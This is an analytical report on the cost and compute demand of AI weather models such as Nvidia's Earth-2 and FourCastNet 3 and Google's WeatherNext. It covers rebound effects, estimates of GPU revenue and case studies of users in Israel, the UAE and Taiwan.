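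Fine-tuning requires more GPUs than forecasting. One copy of FourCastNet 3 fits on a single GPU when it makes a forecast, but training also has to store the intermediate results of every calculation. Bonev and colleagues had to split each copy across four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory in the first stage of training and across 16 during fine-tuning. A forecaster who wants to fine-tune a model like this needs a group of linked data-centre GPUs, at least for a few hours.

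### How much cheaper is AI than physics?

ECMWF's physics-based model takes about an hour to make a 15-day forecast on 96 AMD processors, according to Bonev and colleagues. They say FourCastNet 3 is about 60 times faster, "barring the differences in hardware and resolution", but both differences are large.

The speed-up compares one GPU with 96 CPUs. In processor time, the physics-based forecast takes 5,760 minutes and the AI forecast takes one. This overstates the gap, because an H100 costs much more than a CPU. Comparing the cost of the two forecasts would be fairer, and ECMWF's supercomputer contract allows at least a rough comparison.

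ECMWF agreed to pay the French company Atos more than €80 million over four years for its current machine. Muir (2020), in *Atos to provide ECMWF with supercomputer*, gave the value as $89 million. ECMWF's tender for a replacement, listed by the procurement website Stotles, describes the main part of the current machine as four systems, each with 1,920 nodes of two AMD processors, or 15,360 processors in total. Dividing the $89 million by the hours these processors could run in four years gives about 17 cents per processor-hour. At that rate, one physics-based forecast costs about $16, while one minute on an H100 costs five cents. On this estimate, the AI forecast is about 320 times cheaper.

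The estimate excludes ECMWF's electricity and any later changes to the contract. It also doesn't adjust for resolution. ECMWF's model has a grid of about nine kilometres and FourCastNet 3's is roughly three times coarser, so the physics-based model covers about ten times as many points. If an AI model with an equally fine grid cost ten times as much to run as FourCastNet 3, it would still be about 30 times cheaper than ECMWF's model. Neither forecast's cost includes the data assimilation that produces its starting conditions.

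Physics-based ensembles have stayed small because each member takes so much computing. Running 50 members at once, on 96 processors each, takes 4,800 processors, nearly a third of ECMWF's machine, for an hour. Running 10,000 would take the whole machine more than two and a half days, and the early part of the forecast would be out of date before the run finished. FourCastNet 3 needs 167 GPU-hours for 10,000 members, which costs about $490 whether it runs on one GPU for a week or 167 GPUs for an hour.

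### When cheaper forecasts lead to more computing

If forecasters made the same number of forecasts as before, AI would reduce their spending on computing to almost nothing. But they may make more forecasts because each one is cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. Sometimes the extra use is large enough to outweigh the saving, which is called the Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in many more places.

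Total spending on computing is the number of forecasts multiplied by the cost of each. If the cost falls by a factor of *k*, spending rises only if people make more than *k* times as many forecasts. Economists describe how strongly people respond to a lower price with the price elasticity of demand, written here as a positive number *ε*. If *ε* stays the same at every price:

*new spending = old spending × k^(ε − 1)*

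When forecasts get cheaper, total spending on them rises if the elasticity *ε* is greater than 1 and falls if it is less. If forecasts become 300 times cheaper and the elasticity is 0.8, forecasters make about 96 times as many and spend about a third as much as before. With an elasticity of 1.2, they make about 940 times as many and spend about three times as much. Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity for weather forecasts, and it probably varies widely between users.

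Mike Pritchard described a strong response in one industry, insurance, when he spoke to Nellis about insurers' 10,000-member ensembles. An insurer that wants to know whether a particular property might flood needs a large ensemble and a detailed calculation for every member, but has had to choose between them. "The tension is gone," Pritchard said, because AI is so much faster.

Such an ensemble has 200 times as many members as a conventional one of 50. On the cost estimate above, the 10,000 AI members cost about $490, which is still less than the roughly $790 for 50 physics-based members. Running the larger ensemble uses up about 60% of the saving from switching to AI. But an insurer would rarely have run the physics-based ensemble itself, so the whole $490 is usually new spending, and all of it goes on GPUs.

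Demand depends heavily on how often insurers run these ensembles, which Pritchard didn't say. Running one every day would keep about seven H100s busy and cost an insurer $179,000 a year, while running one a year for a study of extreme weather would cost $490. Pritchard also works for a company that would like large ensembles to become normal, although his point about speed is consistent with the published figures.

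The rebound will be large only if the cost of computing is what keeps people from making more forecasts. Once a 50-member ensemble costs $2.50, a further price cut won't persuade many people to run another. Other limits, including storage, then matter more. One 15-day forecast from Atlas, Nvidia's other global model, produces almost 78 million numbers a step and fills about 19 gigabytes if the user keeps everything. An ensemble of 10,000 would fill 187 terabytes, more than ten times the size of the data used to train the model. Insurers can avoid this by saving only the variables and places they need.

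Larger ensembles also bring diminishing returns. When an ensemble estimates the chance of rain at 10%, the typical sampling error is about 4 percentage points with 50 members and 0.3 points with 10,000. Making the error 14 times smaller takes 200 times as much computing. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't need that precision, but an insurer studying one-in-a-thousand floods does, and might reasonably want 100,000 members. An ensemble of 10,000 would contain about ten such floods on average but could easily contain seven or thirteen, so it would give only a rough estimate of the risk.

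### Finer grids, longer forecasts and more frequent training

Forecasters could also use cheaper computing to make better forecasts. FourCastNet 3 produces a 60-day forecast in under four minutes, so a weather service that extended its four daily ensembles from 15 days to 60 would need a little over half of one H100's time.

A finer grid would increase demand further, because halving the distance between points quadruples their number. If computing grows in proportion to the number of points, a model like FourCastNet 3 with a one-kilometre grid would need almost 800 times as much computing as it does today. Running four 50-member ensembles a day would then require about 110 H100s and cost about $2.8 million a year. That is a substantial expense for a weather service, but it would add little to Nvidia's sales.

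Data to train a global model at one kilometre is hard to find, because ERA5's grid is about 30 kilometres. Somebody would first have to produce years of global weather data at one kilometre, probably by running a physics-based model. AI could therefore increase demand for conventional simulation, and Nvidia would benefit most if those simulations ran on GPUs.

A developer that repeated FourCastNet 3's H100 training stages every week would keep about 490 GPUs busy all year and spend $12.6 million. A forecaster probably has little reason to retrain a whole model that often, because only one year of new weather data becomes available each year. Research groups that try many different designs are more likely to need this much computing.

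Public weather centres have long used cheaper computing to improve their forecasts. According to Hawkins and Weger's *HPC2020*, ECMWF replaces its supercomputer every four or five years on average, and it expected the current one to be about five times as fast as the last. It could have bought a machine that did the old work for less. A centre with a fixed budget may likewise spend its savings from AI on finer physics-based models or more research. Its total spending on computing would then stay about the same, and Nvidia would benefit if a larger share went to GPUs.

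### Physics-based models on GPUs

Physics-based models may offer Nvidia a larger market than AI forecasts do. Most weather centres still run them on CPUs, but several are adapting the code for GPUs. Switzerland's weather service did this early. The German Climate Computing Centre, whose simulations cover decades instead of days, has ordered a supercomputer based on Nvidia's GB200 chips for 2028, according to ServerNews' *В Германии появится суперкомпьютер на базе NVIDIA GB200 Grace Blackwell* (2026).

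*GPU-adaptation of the IFS for EuroHPC machines*, by Lange, Reuter and colleagues, describes running ECMWF's own model on JUPITER, a European supercomputer with Nvidia chips. A forecast at the usual nine-kilometre resolution used 40 GPUs, and one at 4.4 kilometres used 128. As an illustration, if 40 GPUs took an hour to produce a 15-day forecast, as the 96 AMD processors do, one ensemble member would take 40 GPU-hours, compared with one GPU-minute for FourCastNet 3. Running 50 members at once would take 2,000 GPUs.

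The number of chips needed rises quickly as the grid gets finer. A physics-based model becomes unstable if a disturbance in the air can cross more than about one cell in one time step, a limit called the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition. Halving the width of the cells therefore requires twice as many time steps as well as four times as many cells, so the computing grows about eightfold. An AI model has no such limit, so it can keep its six-hour steps on a finer grid.

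Weather centres will move their models to GPUs only if GPUs are better value for money, which isn't yet clear. Lange and colleagues found that the GPU version of ECMWF's model was "already competitive" with the same number of CPUs on JUPITER. The GPU version has had much less tuning, so it should improve. But GPUs are expensive, and a centre would need them to be considerably faster before it replaced its CPUs just to run these models.

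A weather centre that buys GPUs to train AI models has more reason to adapt its physics-based models to run on them too. ECMWF has already added GPUs to its data centre in Bologna for both kinds of work. In ECMWF's *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts*, Peter Dueben, the centre's head of Earth system modelling, named kilometre-scale physics-based models and GPU-driven AI forecasts as the two areas of rapid progress. If free AI models encourage weather centres to buy their first GPUs, they could help Nvidia sell many more chips than the AI forecasts themselves need.

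Nvidia can't count on winning those sales. Lange and colleagues said that one of ECMWF's main reasons for supporting GPUs was to increase competition when it buys a supercomputer. Their software keeps a single version of the scientific code, translates it automatically for GPUs, and supports both Nvidia's and AMD's programming platforms. Engineers from both companies have helped speed up one of its main components. ECMWF included the GPU version in the performance tests for its next supercomputer, which is due to replace the current one after October 2027.

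Other European buyers have chosen AMD. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, uses AMD chips. It is one of the supercomputers ECMWF's model has to run on for Destination Earth, the European Union's project to build digital twins of the planet. LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, will also use AMD chips and will cost €387.8 million (about $449 million), according to The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. Weather and climate scientists will share LUMI-AI with many other users, so only part of that sum counts as spending on weather.

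### Weather budgets and Nvidia's revenue

The budgets of large weather centres give a rough upper limit on what Nvidia could earn from them. In February 2020 the British government announced £1.2 billion, then worth about $1.56 billion, for the Met Office's supercomputing over ten years. That month the American weather agency NOAA announced a contract worth up to $505 million over as long as ten years for its forecasting computers.

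| Weather centre | Contract or budget | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | $89 million over four years | $22 million |
| UK Met Office | About $1.56 billion over ten years | $156 million |
| NOAA | Up to $505 million over up to ten years | $51 million |

Together these come to about $229 million a year. The sums aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different services and NOAA has other computers for research. The money also pays for storage, networks and support, so only part of it could go to chipmakers.

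Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, or about $53 million an hour. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the total. If the three weather centres had spent their whole supercomputing budgets on Nvidia chips, a year's spending would have equalled a little over four hours of the company's revenue.

There are many other weather centres, in China, Japan, Germany and elsewhere. On the generous assumptions that all of them together spend ten times as much as these three and that every dollar goes to Nvidia, the total would be $2.3 billion a year, or 0.5% of the company's revenue at its current rate.

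This limit leaves out companies that start making their own forecasts. Many companies could do this because the cost is so low, but for the same reason each would add little demand for chips. The next table uses invented numbers of users and prices all GPU time at $2.95 an hour.

| Use | H100s busy all year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 weather services, each making four 50-member ensembles a day | 28 | $0.7 million |
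| 1,000 companies, each making a 10,000-member ensemble every day | 6,900 | $179 million |
| 1,000 organisations, each training a model like FourCastNet 3 once a year | 10,200 | $264 million |

The total of about $444 million is less than 0.1% of Nvidia's revenue, and rental companies would keep part of it to cover electricity, buildings and their own profit. Much larger ensembles or finer grids could multiply the total, but these users would have to spend more than ten times as much as in this optimistic case to reach 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

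Weather customers may still matter to Nvidia because they would diversify its customer base. More than half of its data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion, came from operators of the very largest data centres, which Nvidia calls hyperscale, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Another $47.5 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. A weather service or insurer that bought its own GPUs would probably belong to this second group, which Nvidia has good reason to enlarge. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus 3%. That 3%, or $3.9 billion, is more than the generous estimate of what all the world's weather centres spend on supercomputers in a year.

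## Who uses Earth-2, and does their use lead to chip purchases?

Weather services, energy companies and insurers in several countries use Earth-2, and a few rely on it for regular forecasts. None appears to have said publicly that it bought GPUs because of Earth-2, and Nvidia hasn't published a figure for chip sales resulting from it. In the best-documented cases, the user probably already had Nvidia GPUs, or Nvidia supplied the computing time.

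### What the named users were doing

When it released the models in January 2026, Nvidia named 14 organisations that were using Earth-2 and described what ten of them were doing:

| User | Earth-2 model | Purpose | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightband, an American start-up | Medium Range (Atlas) | Daily global forecasts | In operation |
| Israel Meteorological Service | CorrDiff | Detailed regional forecasts | In operation |
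| GCL, a Chinese energy company | Not named | Predicting solar power output | In operation |
| Southwest Power Pool, an American grid operator, with Hitachi | Nowcasting and FourCastNet 3 | Wind forecasts for the same day and the next | In use |
| S&P Global Energy | CorrDiff | Local climate risk | In use |
| AXA, an insurer | FourCastNet | Simulating thousands of hypothetical hurricanes | Research |
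| Eni, an oil and gas company | FourCastNet and CorrDiff | Forecasting weather and gas demand weeks ahead | Testing |
| US National Weather Service | The new models | Improving its forecasting work | Evaluating |
| The Weather Company | Nowcasting | Local severe weather | Evaluating |
| TotalEnergies | Nowcasting | Short-term risks to energy operations | Evaluating |

Nvidia gave no details for the other four, which were Taiwan's Central Weather Administration, the energy-trading suppliers Jua and Metdesk, and the flood-risk company JBA Risk Management.

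Operational use is a better sign of lasting demand than evaluation, since an organisation can evaluate a free model by renting a GPU for a few days and then stop. But of the three operational users, only Brightband was definitely running a model that was new in January. Israel's service was using CorrDiff, which Nvidia had released earlier, so its use isn't evidence of demand created by the January release.

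Xcel Energy, an American electricity company, wasn't on the January list. It sometimes cuts the power in high winds to keep its lines from starting wildfires, so it needs to know a day or two ahead where the wind will be dangerous. According to DISTRIBUTECH's *500 Meters and 48 Hours*, the programme entry for a talk in March 2027, Xcel feeds a global ensemble forecast into CorrDiff and then into WindNinja, a program that calculates how terrain affects the wind. This refines the forecast's resolution from about 27 kilometres to 500 metres. In a check against 246 weather stations, the system was about 25% more accurate than NOAA's HRRR model and gave 36 to 48 hours more warning.

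The 25% improvement is in probabilistic accuracy, where an ensemble has a natural advantage over HRRR's single forecasts. Some of the improvement may also come from WindNinja, which isn't part of Earth-2. The entry has no information on what hardware Xcel uses.

### Israel's rain forecasts

The Israel Meteorological Service trained CorrDiff to imitate its own regional version of ICON, a physics-based weather model. The resulting system, which the service calls F3, turns a coarse global forecast from ECMWF into a range of possible rainfall maps with 2.5-kilometre detail within minutes. Nvidia says in its account of the project that F3 runs four times a day, though the January announcement gave the figure as up to eight. The police, the fire service and the national road company have begun to use the forecasts.

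Amir Givati, the service's director, said that after a recent rainstorm F3 had predicted six-hour rainfall better than any of the service's other models. Before a storm in early January that brought 150 millimetres of rain in six hours, the service produced a map of likely flooding, and the authorities used it to close roads. An average over a whole rainy season would be more convincing than these individual storms. Nvidia also says F3 saved Tel Aviv 20 to 30% of its budget for preparing for events such as floods, but doesn't explain the calculation.

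Givati's best-known claim is that Earth-2 models gave the service "a 90% reduction in compute time" at 2.5-kilometre resolution, compared with a conventional physics-based model on a CPU cluster. The figure covers the time needed to produce a forecast and excludes the computing used to train CorrDiff, including the ICON runs it learned from. ICON also calculates the full state of the atmosphere, whereas the service designed F3 to predict rain.

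The saving in money can also differ from the saving in time. If an hour on the GPUs costs twice as much as an hour on the CPU cluster, a forecast that takes 90% less time is 80% cheaper. To work out the saving, another weather service would need to know how many GPUs and CPUs Givati was comparing, and neither he nor Nvidia gives those numbers.

The number of GPUs could be very small. For Taiwan, Mardani and colleagues reported that one GPU was at least 22 times faster than 928 CPU cores, so an hour on the GPU replaced about 20,000 core-hours. (A core is one of a CPU's separate calculating units.) Israel's service had a cluster of about 1,400 cores, according to *Israel uses ECMWF supercomputer to advance regional forecasting*, by Khain, Shtivelman and colleagues. At the Taiwanese rate, one GPU would do an hour of that cluster's work in about four minutes, a reduction of 93%. The two countries'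 models differ and the Israeli cluster may have grown, but a single GPU could plausibly account for the whole 90%.

Israel is still the most likely case of a purchase connected with Earth-2. Nvidia says the service built its own system "across hardware and software", which suggests the service acquired GPUs for F3. Nvidia doesn't say which GPUs, how many, when the service got them or what they cost.

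### Fog forecasts in the United Arab Emirates

G42, an AI and cloud computing company in the United Arab Emirates, built a forecasting system with an older FourCastNet model and two versions of CorrDiff. One version covers the whole country at two-kilometre resolution, and its wind forecasts show how Abu Dhabi's buildings slow the afternoon sea breeze. The other covers the area around the city at 200 metres and captures how coastal islands and urban development affect the local weather. One of the system's main purposes is to predict dense fog, a frequent cause of fatal car crashes in the country.

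The United Arab Emirates had its heaviest rain in 75 years in April 2024, when more than 250 millimetres fell in less than a day. G42 later produced a version of CorrDiff optimised for rain, which reproduced the storm's structure better than the previous version. Nvidia says the model's rainfall amounts broadly match observations and that G42 is still analysing them, so it's too early to judge the system's accuracy.

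One day of forecasts takes 170 seconds of GPU time, which costs about 14 cents at November 2026 rental prices for an H100. G42's conventional model, WRF, takes 960 core-hours to produce a day of data at 200 metres. The ratio is again about 20,000 core-hours to one GPU-hour.

This comparison leaves out the computing needed to make the training data. G42 trained CorrDiff on five years of WRF simulations. If each simulated day took the same 960 core-hours, the 200-metre data alone required about 1.75 million core-hours. A forecaster that made a new seven-day forecast every day would save that much computing in about nine months. However, making the training data required CPUs, most of which come from companies other than Nvidia.

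G42 trained and runs the system on its own cluster of H100s, using up to 64 for training. It needs far fewer for forecasting, since a server with eight H100s could produce a week's forecast in about two and a half minutes. G42 sells AI and cloud computing, so it has many other uses for the cluster and probably didn't buy it for weather forecasts.

### Taiwan's GPUs

Taiwan's Central Weather Administration already owned Nvidia GPUs before the January release. Its current computer, in service since February 2024, includes 192 A100s for AI, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The system cost NT$1.5 billion (about $47.5 million), but most of it is a Fujitsu supercomputer, and the GPUs' share of the price isn't public. The agency started building the system in 2021. Its work with Nvidia on CorrDiff began in 2022, as Taiwan News reported, so CorrDiff can't have been the original reason for the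 computer.

Less than five months after the computer's launch, Chuang and Chen (2024) reported that the agency was already short of computing power, and President William Lai promised three more generations of machines over nine years. In 2023, the agency had proposed a plan to increase its GPU capacity. It is now buying the first of the new machines for installation in 2027, according to Washinmura's *Weather Forecasts Within 1km* (2026), an automated repost of a press report. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the next machine is due in January 2029 at a new site in Hsinchu, which the cabinet approved because the agency had run out of space.

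Taiwan therefore offers some evidence that AI forecasting leads a weather service to plan for more GPUs, but much weaker evidence that Earth-2 does. The Central Weather Administration uses six AI models that it developed with Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, according to the Taipei Times (2026). It could run several of them on the same GPUs if Nvidia's models didn't exist. Its average error in predicting a typhoon's position 24 hours ahead fell from 65 kilometres in 2024 to 57 in 2025, and the head of its forecast centre linked the improvement to AI in general. The new machines must also run physics-based models. In a report on a 2024 supercomputing conference, the agency listed AI and GPU-based forecasting models among the reasons for the programme, and some of the GPU-based models may well be physics-based. The published reports don't name the maker of the new machines' chips.

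Another Taiwanese agency, the National Science and Technology Center for Disaster Reduction, received its computing time from Nvidia. 江, 朱 and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI區域模式 StormCast作業化測試* that the centre wanted to adapt StormCast, Nvidia's earlier model for individual storms, from the plains of the central United States to Taiwan's mountains. In August and September 2025 it trained the model on Taipei-1, a supercomputer that Nvidia built with 512 H100s. The centre contributed research staff and knowledge of local weather.

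The longest training experiment took 2,280 GPU-hours, which would cost about $6,700 at November 2026 prices. The centre then moved its work to a Taiwanese national supercomputer and reproduced the results there. By April 2026 StormCast was running four times a day, predicting wind, temperature and rain for the next 12 hours, and the centre was publishing the forecasts on its weather-monitoring website.

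This project gave GPUs work to do but did not lead to an obvious sale. Taiwan's National Center for High-Performance Computing, which runs the national supercomputer, has ordered a lot of Nvidia hardware, including more than 1,700 H200 GPUs for a new AI machine. But Nvidia listed language models and quantum research as purposes of that machine along with climate science, and a weather model that can train in a few thousand GPU-hours would use very little of its capacity, since 1,700 GPUs provide that much computing in under an hour and a half.

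### The appeal of "sovereign" forecasting

Nvidia promotes Earth-2 on its product page as a way to build "sovereign AI weather systems". A sovereign forecast here is one that a country or company produces with models and computers it controls. Nvidia's main example is Israel's F3.

Most users receive their forecasts as data from a weather centre or private supplier, which runs a model once for all its customers. Supplying another customer requires almost no extra computing, and the supplier chooses the chips. If 30 countries each made their own forecast rather than buying the same one, there would be 30 sets of calculations instead of one, and perhaps 30 purchases of hardware. Nvidia can therefore gain from sovereign forecasting even if the forecasts are no better.

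Much of the extra hardware would stand idle. By the earlier estimate, 200 weather services would need only about 28 H100s for routine ensembles if they could share them perfectly. If each service bought one eight-GPU server, they would own 1,600 GPUs. The numbers differ because servers come in fixed sizes and the services would keep them free for urgent forecasts.

There are good reasons to accept that waste. A weather service with its own system can run an extra forecast when a storm approaches, add data from local stations, and keep working if a supplier raises its prices or cuts off access. An energy trader can avoid revealing which places interest it. Israel's service also had a more practical reason. Khain and colleagues wrote that its small cluster could run routine regional forecasts but not regional ensembles or extensive research, so it used ECMWF's supercomputer to do more. CorrDiff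 can produce many versions of a local forecast on a much smaller machine.

This independence is only partial. F3 needs a new ECMWF forecast for every run, and G42's system starts from an analysis by the American weather agency. If either supplier stopped sending data, the local GPUs would have no current data to process. HealDA could replace the analysis, but it needs observations from satellites that other countries operate. A government that runs its own forecasts to rely less on foreign ones would also rely more on an American company's chips.

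A sovereign system doesn't require buying hardware. Nvidia says users can run one on their own premises, in a national data centre or in the cloud. Cloud use leads to chip sales only if the cloud company buys more GPUs because of it, and a weather service that needs a GPU for a few hours a day is unlikely to change how many the company buys.

### Looking for purchases

Other organisations that use Earth-2 or study the weather have acquired new computers, but their reasons go well beyond Earth-2.

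Southwest Power Pool planned an on-site Nvidia system before its use of Earth-2 became public. The organisation runs the electricity grid from north-west Texas to the Canadian border, and has to study whether the grid can cope before it connects a new power station. These studies had taken 27 months. Hitachi Digital's *Southwest Power Pool (SPP) Partners with Hitachi to Develop Advanced AI Solution* gave the project's goal as an 80% cut in analysis time. Constellation Research's *Southwest Power Pool building small AI factory to better simulate electric grid* (2025) reported that the first phase would start running in late 2025 or early 2026. The Earth-2 wind forecasts may now run on the same machines. That would make the system more useful and might help justify a larger one next time, but the grid studies were the reason for this one.

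In July 2026 the US Naval Postgraduate School launched an Nvidia DGX GB300 system for weather modelling, cybersecurity, and ocean and operations research (Edwards, 2026, *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer*). The German Climate Computing Centre has ordered a GB200-based supercomputer that is more clearly for climate work. Neither purchase has a known connection to Earth-2, and both organisations had independent reasons to want GPUs.

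The US National Weather Service, the largest weather agency on Nvidia's list, has chosen other suppliers for its main computing. In July 2026 its parent agency, NOAA, announced that it would move its operational forecasting from its own supercomputers to Google Cloud by December 2027. Google's Mitchell (2026) writes in *Modernizing the skies* that the main machines there will use AMD's CPUs. NOAA also built its first AI forecasting models, the AIGFS suite, on technology from Google DeepMind. The weather service could still rent Nvidia GPUs to run Earth-2, and NOAA says the cloud will give it access to the latest chips. In October, Robles (2026) reported in *NOAA wants better forecasts* that the agency was still working out how to make the move. But so far the agency has given its largest computing contract to a competitor, despite an evaluation of Earth-2.

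Even a customer that switches to Nvidia may spend very little. Nvidia's *Power Tool* estimated the yearly cost of detailed forecasts for Taiwan, with thousand-member ensembles and one retraining a year. A CPU cluster and its electricity would cost nearly $3 million, compared with about $60,000 for a system with one H100. Few weather services would have spent $3 million on such large ensembles, so the comparison overstates the saving. Nvidia counted nearly 200 regional weather data centres worldwide. If each spent $60,000 a year, the total would be $12 million, or about 14 minutes of Nvidia's revenue.

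Nvidia's accounts don't show how much it has earned from Earth-2, because they have no separate line for weather. A sale to an insurer would be grouped with sales to banks and carmakers, and a GPU rented through the cloud would appear as a sale to the cloud company.

Download counts don't show whether users bought new GPUs, and they are a poor measure of use. A programmer's automated tests may download the same model hundreds of times, while a national weather service can download it once and run it for years.

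Testimonials are more informative because they identify a user and a purpose, but Nvidia chooses which ones to publish. A weather service that tried Earth-2 and gave up would not appear. Some of the people quoted also have ties to Nvidia. Brightband belongs to its programme for start-ups, and Hitachi sells systems built with its chips. Their statements may still be true, but they praise faster or better forecasts, which doesn't show that Earth-2 led anyone to buy chips. A forecaster could like Earth-2 because it needs so few GPUs.

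Procurement documents would provide better evidence. If a weather service tested bidders' machines with Atlas or StormScope, as ECMWF is doing with its own physics-based model, that would suggest an Earth-2 model had influenced what the service bought.

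## How does Nvidia's approach differ from Google's?

Google and Nvidia both give away weather models that businesses may use, but they make money in different ways. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model. Google keeps the weights of its newest model, WeatherNext 3, runs the model itself, and supplies the forecasts through Search, Maps and its cloud services. The weights it gives away are for an older model, WeatherNext 2, which also runs on Nvidia GPUs, so Google's release can bring Nvidia customers too.

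### How Google opened its models

| Date | Release | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GraphCast | Weights, for non-commercial use |
| December 2024 | GenCast | Weights, for non-commercial use |
| November 2025 | WeatherNext 2 | Forecasts |
| 6 August 2026 | WeatherNext 2 and two related models | Code and weights, for any use |
| 3 September 2026 | WeatherNext 3 | Forecasts |
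| 13 November 2026 | PARDIG and SatWeave | Rainfall and satellite datasets |

Google's first two models were of little use to businesses. Their weights had a non-commercial licence, according to DataNorth's *Google DeepMind open sources WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones*, so an energy trader could experiment with GraphCast but couldn't build a product with it. WeatherNext 2 was more closed at first. Google introduced it in November 2025 (Çıtak, 2025, *Google’s WeatherNext 2 pushes global forecasting to one hour resolution*) but didn't release the weights for almost nine months.

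Nvidia could therefore fairly be called the more open of the two companies when it released its Earth-2 models in January 2026. That changed on 6 August, when Google DeepMind announced in *WeatherNext* (2026) that it was releasing WeatherNext 2, a version specialised for tropical cyclones, and a small version called WeatherNext 2-mini. Google licenses the code under Apache 2.0 and everything else, including the weights, under CC BY 4.0. This Creative Commons licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they credit the source, and Google can't revoke the licence for anyone who follows its terms. Nvidia's licence for Atlas, its main global model, is more restrictive.

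GraphCast and GenCast are still available in the same place, under the names WeatherNext Graph and WeatherNext Gen. Google's licence notice makes no exception for them, which suggests that businesses can now use their weights too. A careful company would still check the files first.

Four weeks after opening WeatherNext 2, Google replaced it as its leading model with WeatherNext 3, which is available only as forecasts. Google's specification page for WeatherNext 3 lists where to get the data but doesn't offer weights, and the newest model on Google's list of open models is WeatherNext 2. Google has given businesses its second-best model, whereas Nvidia published Atlas as soon as it announced the model. Nvidia doesn't depend on selling forecasts, so it has less to lose by publishing its latest work.

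Nvidia also gives away a broader set of tools than Google. Google's MetNet model forecasts rain over the next 12 hours, but it isn't among the open WeatherNext models, which also have no equivalent of Nvidia's HealDA, which estimates the current atmosphere from observations, or CorrDiff, which adds local detail. A weather service that wants one global model under a simple licence would probably prefer Google's, but one that wants to build a whole forecasting system would find more of the parts at Nvidia.

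### How WeatherNext 2 makes an ensemble

Each forecast in an ensemble has to differ from the others in a plausible way. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's cyclone model creates these differences, and WeatherNext 2 has almost the same design. The model draws 32 random numbers and multiplies them by a table of learned values. The results adjust the layers that rescale intermediate calculations throughout the network. The network then takes the two latest states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and produces the next state in a single pass, whereas GenCast, a diffusion model, needed many. Google says WeatherNext 2 is eight times faster.

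Google trained the network to minimise CRPS separately at each location. On its own, that goal can reward the meaningless patchwork that FourCastNet 3's developers warned about. WeatherNext 2 largely avoids the problem because the same 32 numbers affect the whole globe. The network can't use so few numbers to vary a million grid points independently, so it has to learn changes that make sense together. If one draw moves a storm north, the wind, pressure and rain should move with it.

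*WeatherNext 3*, a paper by Google's researchers, reports that individual forecasts from both WeatherNext 2 and its successor still contain distinct hexagonal patterns. These follow the mesh of points the network uses for its main calculations, and are most severe in forecasts of rain and of readings at weather stations. They matter less in an ensemble's median or its estimated chance of rain, which most forecasters use.

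Google also trained four copies of the network separately, so they learned slightly different things from the same data. The differences between their forecasts help to show how much uncertainty comes from the model itself. Each copy has 183.8 million weights, according to a Hugging Face page for an outside programmer's adaptation. Atlas has 4.3 billion, about 23 times as many. Nvidia's researchers concluded from Atlas that a large, general-purpose network is enough for the highest accuracy. Google has kept a smaller network designed for a sphere, though it made WeatherNext 3 larger than WeatherNext 2.

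A 15-day forecast from the cyclone model takes about a minute on a TPU v5p, one of Google's own AI chips. In live use, Alet and colleagues first made 16 forecasts with each of the four networks, on 64 TPUs at once, and picked 50 of the 64 forecasts for the regular ensemble. For an ensemble of 1,000, they made 960 more on 256 TPUs. All 1,024 forecasts take about 17 hours of TPU time. If Google produced such an ensemble four times a day, it would keep the equivalent of three TPUs busy. Google uses hundreds at a time because forecasters need the results within minutes.

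### What WeatherNext 3 adds

WeatherNext 2 starts from an ECMWF analysis. ECMWF makes one every six hours and needs several more hours to gather observations and publish the result, so the latest available analysis describes the atmosphere as it was 6 to 12 hours ago. That delay hardly affects a forecast for next week, but a thunderstorm can form and disappear in that time.

WeatherNext 3 also uses images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same place on Earth and so can track weather as it develops. Google combines the images into an hourly global picture that is ready about an hour later. At 14:00 Greenwich time, for example, the latest ECMWF analysis is from 06:00. Google uses ECMWF's forecast to bring it forward to 08:00, then adds the six hourly satellite pictures from 08:00 to 13:00. The hourly pictures let the model start a new forecast every hour. In Google's tests,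 running the same model every hour instead of every six hours gained two to three hours of lead time for rain.

Only the four main daily runs forecast 15 days ahead. The other 20 stop at 48 hours because a few hours of newer satellite data make little difference beyond that.

Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) describes forecasts "roughly five times sharper" than WeatherNext 2's, but the resolution depends on what is being forecast. The model predicts temperature and humidity near the ground on a five-kilometre grid. Wind near the ground, cloud and rain are on a grid of about ten kilometres, and conditions higher in the atmosphere are still on a 25-kilometre grid.

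For the five-kilometre forecasts, Google trained part of the network on readings from weather stations, ships and buoys. This part uses a place's elevation and whether it is on land or sea to predict the temperature a thermometer there would show. Google left 5% of the land stations out of training and used them for testing. At the airport stations among them, the CRPS for temperature was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's in short-range forecasts, and up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

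Google expects the finer detail to be especially valuable in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, where many countries can't afford detailed regional models. But most of the densely spaced stations in its training data are in Europe and North America. Early versions had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The researchers reduced these biases by adding artificial readings taken from weather analyses at 2,000 random locations an hour. Where stations are sparse, the model therefore relies more on the coarse analyses it was meant to improve on, and there are fewer instruments to check the result.

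How much the rain forecasts improved also depended on the test. Google reported reductions in CRPS of up to 60% against IMERG, a NASA satellite estimate of rainfall, 30% against American radar data and 10% against rain gauges. Google trained WeatherNext 3 on IMERG, so the 60% figure partly reflects how well the model learned to imitate those estimates. The gauges are a more independent test, though they cover the world unevenly.

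Higher in the atmosphere, the new model's scores were about 5% better than WeatherNext 2's, equivalent to roughly six hours of extra lead time. A business that downloads WeatherNext 2 therefore gives up little accuracy in forecasts of large-scale weather patterns several days ahead, but more in forecasts of local temperatures or the next day's rain.

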